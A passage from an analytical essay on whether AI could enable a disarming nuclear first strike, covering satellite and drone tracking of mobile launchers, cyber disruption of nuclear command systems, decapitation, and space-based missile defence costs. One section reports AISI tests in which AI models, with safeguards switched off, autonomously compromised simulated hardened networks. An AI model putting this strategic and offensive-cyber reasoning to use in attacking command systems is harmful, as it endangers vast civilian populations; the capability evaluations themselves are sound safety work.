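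Satellites have since become much cheaper. A Finnish company, ICEYE, has launched 18 radar satellites that each weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million. SpaceX had more than 5,800 communications satellites working in April 2024, so a network of thousands is no longer far-fetched. But small radar satellites save less money than their price suggests. According to Fetter and Sankaran, each one surveys roughly a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, not much less than one of the big satellites. Their main advantage is that there are more of them, so they pass over a given place more often.

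More satellites also weaken some of Li's tricks. If one satellite has a 24 per cent chance of seeing a launcher past the buildings, at least one of ten satellites in unrelated positions has about a 94 per cent chance of seeing it. Trees would still block nearly all of the satellites' views.

MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated the whole sequence from detecting launchers by satellite to planning a barrage against them. MacDonald found that tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. The price would be less of an obstacle if, as Pimpale argues, AI makes military engineering cheap. MacDonald also found that the defender can defeat these systems with countermeasures that are inexpensive or already available, a problem that cheaper engineering would do less to solve. The defender can also jam the satellites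 or shoot at them. If the satellites were important enough that the attacker had to replace them, this would at least warn the defender that something was wrong.

### Drones over North Korea

The most detailed published case that an attacker could find mobile launchers concerns North Korea, a much easier country to search. Lieber and Press mapped its roads and calculated how much of the network American and allied sensors could watch. Radar satellites could see an average of 90 per cent of the roads on a usable pass. If allies shared everything they had, these passes could come as little as 24 minutes apart. A crew would still have time to drive a launcher 16 kilometres between shelters, but they would need to know the satellites' orbits and would have little margin for error.

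They then added drones. Four large drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea's territory could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Mountains and distance would hide most of the rest. Four stealthy drones inside the country could cover 84 per cent if each could fly for up to five minutes to inspect something suspicious. Together, the two groups could cover 97 per cent.

These figures measure how much road the sensors could see, not how many launchers they would identify and destroy. They also assume that the stealthy drones survive and that other sensors direct them. Even so, the study makes a good case that a small, poor country can't protect its missiles just by putting them on trucks.

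The North Korean case is a much weaker guide to China, which has roughly 80 times North Korea's area. Watching China as closely would take more than 300 stealthy drones over its territory at all times, plus replacements for those that needed fuel or that China shot down. The attacker would need fewer if it knew which regions the launchers used, but China could then concentrate its air defences there.

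MacDonald and Lieber and Press also disagree about how well the crews will behave. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) objects that existing studies assume the defender will operate its launchers badly, and argues that simple changes are enough to keep them safe today. Lieber and Press reply to this kind of argument that a defender has to beat every sensor at once, and that many countermeasures create new weaknesses. For example, a crew that stops using its radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. They expect rich countries to cope and weaker ones to struggle. The two sides are fairly close on that point, which makes premise 3 plausible against North Korea and doubtful against Russia or China. In *The End of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and judges American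 prospects for limiting damage to be "poor and declining".

### What machine learning can add

A network that watched every road in China would produce far more pictures than human analysts could examine. Sorting them is the most obvious job for AI, and it involves three tasks.

Software must first recognise a launcher. This should be fairly easy when the launcher looks like one, as with the vehicle for China's DF-31 missile, which Li estimates is 18 metres long and has eight axles. It would be much harder if the defender disguised launchers as something else. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme in the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. They argue that nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even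 in the sharpest satellite image.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are so many trucks. If software flagged 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagged one ordinary truck in a thousand, then among 132 launchers and a million trucks it would flag about 131 launchers and 1,000 trucks. The attacker would have to investigate all of them or accept that most of its barrages would hit ordinary trucks.

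The second task is joining separate sightings into a track, so that the attacker knows the truck entering a tunnel is the one that comes out. Small improvements in accuracy are very valuable because errors accumulate. If the software picks the right vehicle 99 per cent of the time at each junction, tunnel or gap in coverage, it has only a 37 per cent chance of still following the right one after 100 such points. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is 90 per cent. AI could probably help the attacker most with this task, especially if it can recognise an individual vehicle again after losing it.

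Other sensors can supplement radar, since a box that hides a launcher from radar does not hide the signal from its driver's phone. Bracken doubts that any one kind of sensor will be enough and expects the breakthrough to come from combining many sources, including drone video, mobile phone signals, security cameras and hacked computers, with AI deciding where to look next. Sensors on the ground can detect the sound and vibration of passing heavy vehicles. Press adds that some can detect radiation, which sometimes reveals what a vehicle is carrying.

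Bracken's study also gives a reason to expect fast progress. Much of the technology comes from companies that build driverless cars, track deliveries and match drivers with passengers, so armies don't have to develop it from scratch. But those companies usually follow vehicles whose owners want them to be found.

The third task is learning a missile brigade's habits. Launchers need fuel, guards, maintenance and places to hide, so a system that tracked a brigade for years might learn where its vehicles usually go. That could reduce both search time and the number of warheads needed. If the software could rule out three-quarters of the area a launcher might have reached, a barrage that would have taken 16 warheads would take four.

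A defender can hide its wartime behaviour from the attacker's software. Fetter and Sankaran point out that countries may not practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so the software would be learning from behaviour that would change once war seemed near. Li recommends that China occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, in bad weather and without warheads, to show that it can evade tracking. The defender can also use AI to generate false radio messages that sound like a real missile unit, and Fetter and Sankaran think it could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one.

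Press acknowledges that people have fooled earlier AI systems, but expects this to get harder as the software learns from more data. That may be right for decoys that look slightly wrong, but it is less convincing for a launcher that looks just like a lorry, because the picture may contain no difference for the software to learn.

### The Scud hunt and the war record

The best-known attempt to find mobile launchers in wartime failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the sky and flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers and the sites that supported them. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but the US Air Force's survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Some of the targets the aircrews hit were decoys or ordinary vehicles. Crews on patrol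 spotted launches or launchers 42 times, but they could pinpoint the target well enough to drop bombs in only eight of those cases.

Lieber and Press argue in their policy brief that the United States could now tackle the same problem with better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and get the data to commanders much faster. They are right, and while the coalition was improvising in 1991, a state planning a disarming strike would have studied its target for years. Long and Green argue that American intelligence on Soviet mobile missiles was much better than scholars have assumed. But watching launchers in peacetime is easier than following them once they have scattered, and the Soviet Union never scattered its whole force.

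A more recent example is Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Israel gained control of the air over western Iran within days, so its aircraft and drones could wait for launchers to appear. Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, and the number of missiles Iran fired each day fell sharply. This was a far better result than in 1991. Still, Iran fired missiles on the last morning of the war, and one killed four people in Beersheba.

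Israel probably destroyed fewer launchers than the fall in Iran's rate of fire suggests. Israel also bombed the entrances to underground missile bases, which can trap a launcher without damaging it, and Iranian commanders may have been saving missiles. In a conventional war, trapping a launcher for three days helps the attacker nearly as much as destroying it, but after a nuclear first strike, the launcher's crew could dig it out and retaliate.

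The United States and Israel attacked Iran's launchers again in 2026. News reports described American forces using AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets. Software like this can greatly speed up the bombing of fixed targets such as bases, depots and tunnel entrances, but it may not be able to find a launcher that has left its base. Iran was still launching missiles weeks after the first strikes.

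An attacker could not expect even this much success against Russia or China. Both have much stronger air defences than Iran had, and destroying those defences would take days, during which the defender could disperse its launchers or fire its missiles. Russia is also about ten times the size of Iran, and China about six times. The campaigns against Iran reduced its launches gradually, but a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all the launchers before their crews can react. A campaign that destroyed half of Russia's 198 mobile launchers in 12 days would leave 99, and their crews would have had those 12 days to respond.

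An attacker without control of the air might try smuggling in sensors and hiding them on the ground, much as Ukraine smuggled its drones close to Russian bomber bases. Lieber and Press write that ground sensors can watch important road junctions for months or years. AI could let the sensors recognise launchers on their own and transmit only when they detected one, which would make the sensors harder to find. A few dozen around known garrisons might give an attacker excellent warning that launchers were dispersing. Following the launchers across the country afterwards would take many more sensors, and if the defender found even one, it would know to change its routes.

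## Stopping the order to retaliate

Premise 4 is that an attacker could disrupt the defender's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for long enough to matter. Like missile defence, this could make up for a failure to find submarines or mobile launchers. AI has also made its most visible progress here, because it has become very good at breaking into computers and much of a modern command system runs on software.

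### What an attacker would have to disrupt

*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists four jobs for a command system: detect and identify an attack, bring the president and senior advisers together, send the forces an order they can verify, and keep control of whatever survives. Most public detail is about the American system, although the defender in this argument is more often Russia or China.

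American satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars on the ground then track the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that each warning relies on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. A fault or a trick that affects one should not affect the other.

The main command centres are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. If an attack destroyed both, a converted Boeing 747 could take over. One of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes from a randomly chosen base, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and can launch the silo missiles if their control centres are destroyed. Orders can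 travel by telephone line, undersea cable, satellite or radio. Very low-frequency radio waves reach a short way into seawater, so a submarine crew can receive an order without surfacing.

The Congressional Research Service repeats a figure of 250 separate systems, while Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 150. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns over 100. It is hard to say where the system ends because many ordinary military networks feed information into it.

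### Blinding, delaying and severing

An attacker could try to blind this system, to delay it or to sever it.

| Aim | What has to stop working | For how long | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Warning satellites and radars | Until the warheads land | Missiles still in their silos, bombers still on the ground |
| Delay | The decision, or the sending of the order | Minutes to days | Time to destroy weapons it has already located |
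| Sever | Every route by which an order could reach a crew | Until the war is over | Weapons it never found stay unused |

Blinding early-warning sensors would defeat launch on warning, but it wouldn't stop a submarine from retaliating a week later. The United States checks each warning against two kinds of sensor, which makes an attack hard to fake but may make one easier to hide, because an attacker that disabled only the satellites would remove half of the confirmation a president would want before firing. Still, the sudden loss of a warning satellite in a crisis would alarm any competent commander.

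Severing is the only one of these aims that could stop retaliation from weapons the attacker never finds. It is also the hardest, because every link has to be cut and stay cut. Suppose the defender has six independent ways to send an order. The attacker's AI is certain to defeat the four that run on modern software. The other two are old radio links, and the attacker has a one in five chance of disabling each. The chance of cutting all six is then 4 per cent, and better hacking doesn't raise it because the four software links are already certain to fail.

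Those numbers are invented, and real links may share a power supply, a piece of software or a method of encryption. Encryption matters because crews won't act on an order they can't tell from a forgery. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by frontier AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The warning covered digital defences in general, from online banking to government secrets. It shows how links that look independent could fail together, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forge or block a launch order.

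Delaying the order is much easier for the attacker and is probably the most useful of the three options. Winter-Levy suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that cyber operations might give the rest of the strike more time. If the defender would otherwise have launched its silo-based missiles ten minutes before the attacker's warheads arrived, an eleven-minute delay would leave them all in their silos when the warheads hit. A delay of an hour might keep mobile launchers in their garrisons.

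An attacker might be able to delay retaliation without damaging anything, because a leader who receives contradictory reports may wait for better ones. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of senior commanders, or use tailored disinformation to manipulate the indicators that warn of an attack. The US Department of Defense already expects some delay in a nuclear war, because it predicts that nuclear explosions would disrupt some of its communications for minutes to hours.

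But delay does little to help an attacker find hidden weapons. In Stefanick's example of a search for submarines in a bastion, an extra day gives the attacker less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine, or about 5 per cent with much better sonar. Against submarines, a day's delay is therefore very valuable only if the attacker is already trailing them.

### What AI can now do to a network

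The best public evidence on AI and hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed an attack on a much harder network.

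Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders gave it strong security controls and did not deliberately add a way in. The models received only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

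The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The price matters less here than how the models handled unfamiliar defences. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Other tests have also found hacking ability, with limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. The skill extends beyond office networks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

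Models' cyber abilities have improved so quickly that today's results are a poor guide to their limits in a few years. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its previous estimate was 8 months.

### Why a nuclear command system is different

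The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it's possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

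If AISI fixed all of this and the models still won, the result would be weak evidence about NC3, because the task is so different. In Zero Energy the models had to take control of part of one network, and the exact timing didn't matter. An attacker trying to sever a command system would have to disable dozens of systems at the same moment and keep them disabled. Winter-Levy points out that those systems use different frequencies and software and that some may hardly use digital technology at all, so even an AI that could break into any computer might not be able to disable them all by hacking.

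Isolating a system from the internet does not guarantee its safety. The Stuxnet malware, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Command systems are also becoming more like ordinary networks. The Department of Defense requires its modern command systems to be able to run on internet-like networks, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems. These changes may add useful backup routes, but they also give attackers more familiar software to study. Company networks are a poor guide to NC3 now, but they will probably become a better one as old equipment is retired.

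### Secrecy, discovery and rehearsal

The models beat Zero Energy by experimenting on it, which an attacker can't safely do to a nuclear command system. Winter-Levy notes that testing malware on the real target might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a replica, which would be only as good as their knowledge of a very secret system. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American enterprise during a real crisis. If the Americans can't simulate their own system, a foreign attacker is in a worse position. AI could assemble a replica from stolen documents and code faster than human engineers could, but it would have to guess at anything the stolen material didn't cover.

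The attacker would also have to break in well before the war and stay hidden. If it needs access to ten systems, and the defender has a 2 per cent chance each month of discovering each intrusion, the chance that all ten remain secret for a year is about 9 per cent. Discovery would end the attacker's access and could also provoke the defender. American officials say that an attack on their NC3 would be highly escalatory. A defender that found foreign code in its command network during a crisis might well send its submarines to sea and scatter its launchers.

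Defenders can use AI too. They have the source code, can test their own systems without fear of discovery, and can look for flaws before the software goes into service, as *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, advises. Chichester, a British cyber security official, says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that AI is finding vulnerabilities in government that would have taken weeks or months to find.

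Whether this cancels the attacker's advantage depends on how far behind the defender's AI is and how quickly the defender can repair the flaws it finds. Haigh cites AISI reporting that models anyone can download trail the best by four to six months, and expects some comparable to the Astra models during 2027. At that pace, a defender could soon look for most of the flaws the attacker had found. But militaries can take years to replace old equipment, and an attacker with a six-month lead has time to plant something in the defender's systems. The worst case for the defender is a rival whose AI remains far ahead. Even then, the defender could disconnect the computers it no longer trusted and send orders by slower means. The delay would help an attacker who wanted to slow retaliation, but not one who needed to stop the orders from arriving at all.

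### Killing the leaders

The oldest way to stop an order to retaliate is decapitation, which means killing the people who can give the order before they do so. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts on land and to target airborne ones. AI would help less against bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground. An attacker who knows where such a bunker is may still be unable to destroy it, even with a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

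Recent experience with conventional weapons suggests that decapitation is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. On the first morning of the June 2025 war, Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its missile force. Iran began firing ballistic missiles at Israel that evening. A nuclear strike could kill many more people in the chain of command, but nuclear-armed states have planned much more carefully for losing them.

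### Retaliation without a living leader

Cutting every link would not stop a crew that already had its orders.

Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter and follows it. The contents are secret, so nobody outside government can say whether any prime minister has ever ordered retaliation in one. The options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and joining an ally's navy. According to a popular story that comes from a historian, the crew checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but the government has never confirmed this.

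Uncertainty about what the letter says doesn't help an attacker much. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the letter orders retaliation. Even if it cut off British command completely, it would face a 50% chance that the submarine on patrol fires its 40 or so warheads. An attacker willing to accept only two or three warheads can't take that risk. It would still have to find the submarine, and the letter only gives it more time to look.

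Russia's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", is better known and more often misdescribed. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the 1980s. Its main component is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to surviving forces, so Moscow can reach its missiles after an attack has destroyed the usual communication links.

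Sources disagree about who or what decides to launch those rockets. Winter-Levy calls Perimeter a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leadership appeared to be gone. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, said after the Cold War that the leadership had to activate the system in a crisis. In his account, if sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to fire. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but Yarynich said they never built it.

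Yarynich's version is more credible than the popular one because he worked on the system, but it is still one person's account of Soviet equipment. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Claims about how much of it Russia has since automated, and whether it is switched on in peacetime, are mostly rumour. An attacker could hope that the officers in the bunker would hesitate or that Perimeter was off, but it would risk losing its cities if it was wrong. However, Perimeter can only order a launch, so it would be useless if the attacker had already destroyed the missiles.

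A government can also give commanders permission in advance. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s, authorising certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Current American policy requires the president's explicit authorisation. If the president dies, the authority passes to a successor, and the host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks how far down the line of succession it might have to go. North Korea has publicly gone further than any other country. Its 2022 law says that an attack endangering its nuclear command system will trigger an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has the equipment or standing orders to do this, so the law may be a bluff, but it is meant to deter a decapitation strike.

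Governments limit such arrangements because each additional person who can fire a nuclear weapon might do so by mistake. China is generally thought to keep tighter control than any other major power, reserving the decision for its top leadership. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for China's arsenal than for any other large one, at least in peacetime. Chinese crews cut off from Beijing would probably have neither the authority to retaliate nor, in many cases, the warheads. The attacker would have to act before a crisis led China to give crews that authority or supply them with warheads.

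## Intercepting the missiles that survive

If a first strike misses a submarine or a few mobile launchers, the attacker's last chance to avoid retaliation is to shoot down the missiles they fire. Premise 5 is that the attacker could do this. The attacker now has to protect its own cities from the country it struck.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on ballistic missile defence since 1957 without showing that any of its systems would work against a realistic ICBM attack. The study considered only North Korea's missiles, not the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces, and still concluded that American defences would probably remain weak for 15 years.

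### Three chances to hit a missile

An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. A defence can try to stop it in any of three phases.

The boost phase is the three to five minutes when the rocket engines are burning. The exhaust is very bright, the missile usually hasn't released any decoys yet, and a single hit can stop every warhead on board. But the interceptor has to be close. To stop some North Korean missiles heading for the American east coast, land-based interceptors would have to be in Russia or China. Newer missiles also leave less time. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. After allowing time to detect the launch and work out where to aim, the American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor would have about 220 seconds to reach the first and 120 seconds to reach the second.

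In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the warhead coasts through space. The defender may have time for more than one shot, and one base can protect a very large area. But with no air to slow anything down, a light balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away the balloons, but only in the last ten seconds or so. The warhead arrives at more than 7 kilometres per second, so the interceptors must be based very close to its target, and each base can protect only a small area, such as one city.

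The main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle that steers itself into the warhead. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Those tests were easier than a real attack would be, because the decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the target and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that none of the tests in that period included realistic decoys.

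CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions whether good decoys are as easy to build as critics have assumed. That doubt is reasonable for Iran or North Korea, but CSIS notes that Russia and China have already put such devices in their nuclear arsenals.

Israel's success against Iranian missiles is also a poor guide. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest, which means about 12 to 24 missiles got past the interceptors. They did minimal damage, but if they had carried nuclear warheads, Israel would have faced a catastrophe. Iran's missiles were also slower than ICBMs.

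### The cost of stopping 50 warheads

Missile defence has historically been a losing investment because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles. The ratio gets worse if each warhead takes several interceptors to stop.

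Suppose 50 warheads survive a first strike, and the attacker fires two interceptors at each. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of success, a warhead gets through only when both shots miss, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The attacker uses 100 interceptors, and two warheads arrive on average. The chance that none arrives is about 13 per cent. Firing four shots at each warhead would raise that chance to 92 per cent, but would require 200 interceptors. At 55 per cent, the success rate in American tests, the attacker would need four shots at each warhead to get the average down to two.

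Now suppose each warhead travels with nine decoys that the attacker can't tell from the warhead. The attacker would face 500 objects, so firing twice at each would take 1,000 interceptors. If it still had only 100, its best option would be to fire one at each of 100 objects chosen at random. That would stop about eight warheads, and about 42 would arrive.

Current American interceptors cost about $70 million each, so 1,000 would cost $70 billion. To offset them, the retaliating country would only have to add 450 decoy balloons. The replacement interceptor now in development will carry several kill vehicles on each rocket, which should help against large numbers of decoys. But the Pentagon expects to pay $18 billion for a programme that includes only 31 of these interceptors.

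As in a first strike, extra shots don't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a shared design flaw or a balloon that every interceptor mistakes for a warhead.

### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of position

Attacking missiles in the boost phase would avoid most of the decoys. For missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, interceptors would probably have to be in orbit to be close enough. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place, because it circles the Earth faster than the Earth turns.

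The American Physical Society calculates that an orbiting interceptor could reach a Hwasong-15 from about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the interceptors were spread evenly, more than 99 per cent of them would be out of range at any moment. Interceptors have roughly half as long to reach a Hwasong-18, so each can cover only about a quarter of the area and the attacker needs about four times as many. The table gives the study's estimates of the smallest constellation that would always have one interceptor in range of each missile.

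| Missiles launched together | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The first column describes a system that fires almost automatically. Taking half a minute to check that the launch was real would more than double the number of interceptors needed against the faster missile. These figures assume that every interceptor works, and they leave out some northern American cities, which would be harder to protect.

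The study estimates that the 5,500-interceptor system would initially cost $100 billion to $180 billion. North Korea could add another missile to its salvo for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. These prices come from a 2012 study, and launch costs have fallen a lot since then. The American Physical Society accepts that this could cut the total by a factor of ten or more.

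In a newer estimate, published in May 2026 and quoted at length in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that engaging ten ICBMs at once would take 7,800 interceptors. If each missile takes two shots, 20 interceptors have to be in range, or about one in every 390. Thin air at that altitude drags satellites down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. At an average of $22 million each, buying and operating them over that period would cost $743 billion. CBO had already assumed very cheap launches, which make up less than 5 per cent of that cost, so any large savings would have to come from the satellites themselves.

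### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is now trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. The programme, Golden Dome, has since adopted a more modest first goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to protect against a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

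Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $448 billion without the orbital interceptors, as Defense One (2026) reports. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute gives a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

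Guetlein objects that outside groups simply scale up the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its plans. Since $185 billion is only a quarter of what CBO estimates the orbiting interceptors alone would cost, the Pentagon must be planning to buy far fewer of them, buy far cheaper ones, or use money from other budgets.

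No country has yet deployed interceptors in orbit. In April 2026 the US Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototypes, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has dropped five companies, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition after the first round of component tests. SpaceX lost only its place in the software contest and is still competing to build hardware, according to UA.News' *SpaceX drops out of US Golden Dome software competition*.

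Money may be a bigger obstacle. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. In September, the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide another $18 billion that Trump had requested. Guetlein has said the interceptors will not go into production if they aren't affordable.

### What AI could improve

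AI could help most in the midcourse phase, by telling warheads from decoys. If software rejected 90 per cent of the balloons in the earlier example and wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the warheads, the attacker would have 94 objects to shoot at instead of 500, and would need 188 interceptors instead of 1,000. About three warheads would arrive on average, one of them because the software had wrongly rejected it. But if the software wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the warheads, ten would arrive unopposed, no matter how many interceptors the attacker had.

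The attacker's software would need good data to learn from, and its rivals control most of that data. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that rivals have strong reasons to hide what their real decoys look like. They could also alter missile tests they expect the attacker to watch, so that its software learns the wrong patterns. Some of the best decoys may not need flight tests. The American Physical Society thinks that hidden tests on the ground might be enough for balloons that enclose warheads.

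There may also be no visible difference for the software to find, as with a missile truck disguised as a lorry. Pimpale suggests using lasers to examine the objects, which would take much less energy than destroying them. This could reveal differences that can't be seen, since a laser that noticeably warmed or pushed an empty balloon would barely affect a bare warhead. The method might not work as well on a balloon with a warhead inside. The American military had a programme to put such lasers on drones, but its 2022 budget request included no money for the programme.

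AI could also help the attacker waste fewer interceptors. In the example without decoys, the attacker could fire one interceptor at each of the 50 warheads, then fire again only at the ten or so it had missed. On average, two warheads would still get through, but the attacker would use about 60 interceptors instead of 100. Software could make these decisions in a fraction of a second, but confirming which warheads the first shots destroyed is harder. The United States has never tested its midcourse system this way, and the system doesn't seem to have sensors that could reliably confirm this.

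Finally, AI could make interceptors cheaper to design and build. Pimpale estimates that it could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and that 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, less than a hundredth of CBO's figure. Pimpale expects savings like these to reverse the cost-exchange ratio, but acknowledges that producing so many interceptors on schedule may depend on manufacturing know-how that AI can't easily supply.

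### Stopping what a first strike leaves behind

A defence that is almost useless against an intact arsenal could still be very valuable to a state that strikes first. If Russia fired all 1,796 of its deployed warheads, 100 interceptors with an 80 per cent success rate would stop about 80, and more than 1,700 would arrive. Against 50 warheads without decoys, the same interceptors would let through about two. CBO says that Russia or China could overwhelm the system it priced, which can engage only ten missiles at a time, but a very successful first strike might leave either country with only ten missiles.

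Striking first also improves the attacker's cost-exchange ratio. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the defender's missiles, the defender has to build 20 more for one more to survive. The American Physical Society's ratio of 1,000 to one would fall to about 50 to one, before counting what the attacker spends on destroying the other 19.

Disrupting the defender's command system would also help, because crews that had lost contact with their commanders would struggle to fire together. The movement of the satellites fills gaps in a constellation within about 200 seconds, so missiles launched one at a time are much easier to stop than a salvo. Pimpale points out that mobile launchers are especially vulnerable to boost-phase defence because each one carries a single missile.

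A surviving submarine is much harder to defend against, because one crew can fire all its missiles from the same place in quick succession. If the 16 missiles on a Russian Borei burned as fast as a Hwasong-18, the attacker would need about 25,600 interceptors in orbit to have one in range of each, even if it fired them without taking any time to decide. The orbits in the American Physical Society's calculation also don't extend far enough north to cover the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its submarines, so covering the Arctic as well would take even more interceptors.

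Suppose the attacker instead relied on midcourse interceptors against the Borei's 64 warheads, with two shots at each warhead and an 80 per cent chance of success per shot. Even without decoys, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through. The attacker could improve its odds by combining all three kinds of defence. If each stopped 70 per cent of what reached it, fewer than 3 per cent of the warheads, or about two of the 64, would survive all three.

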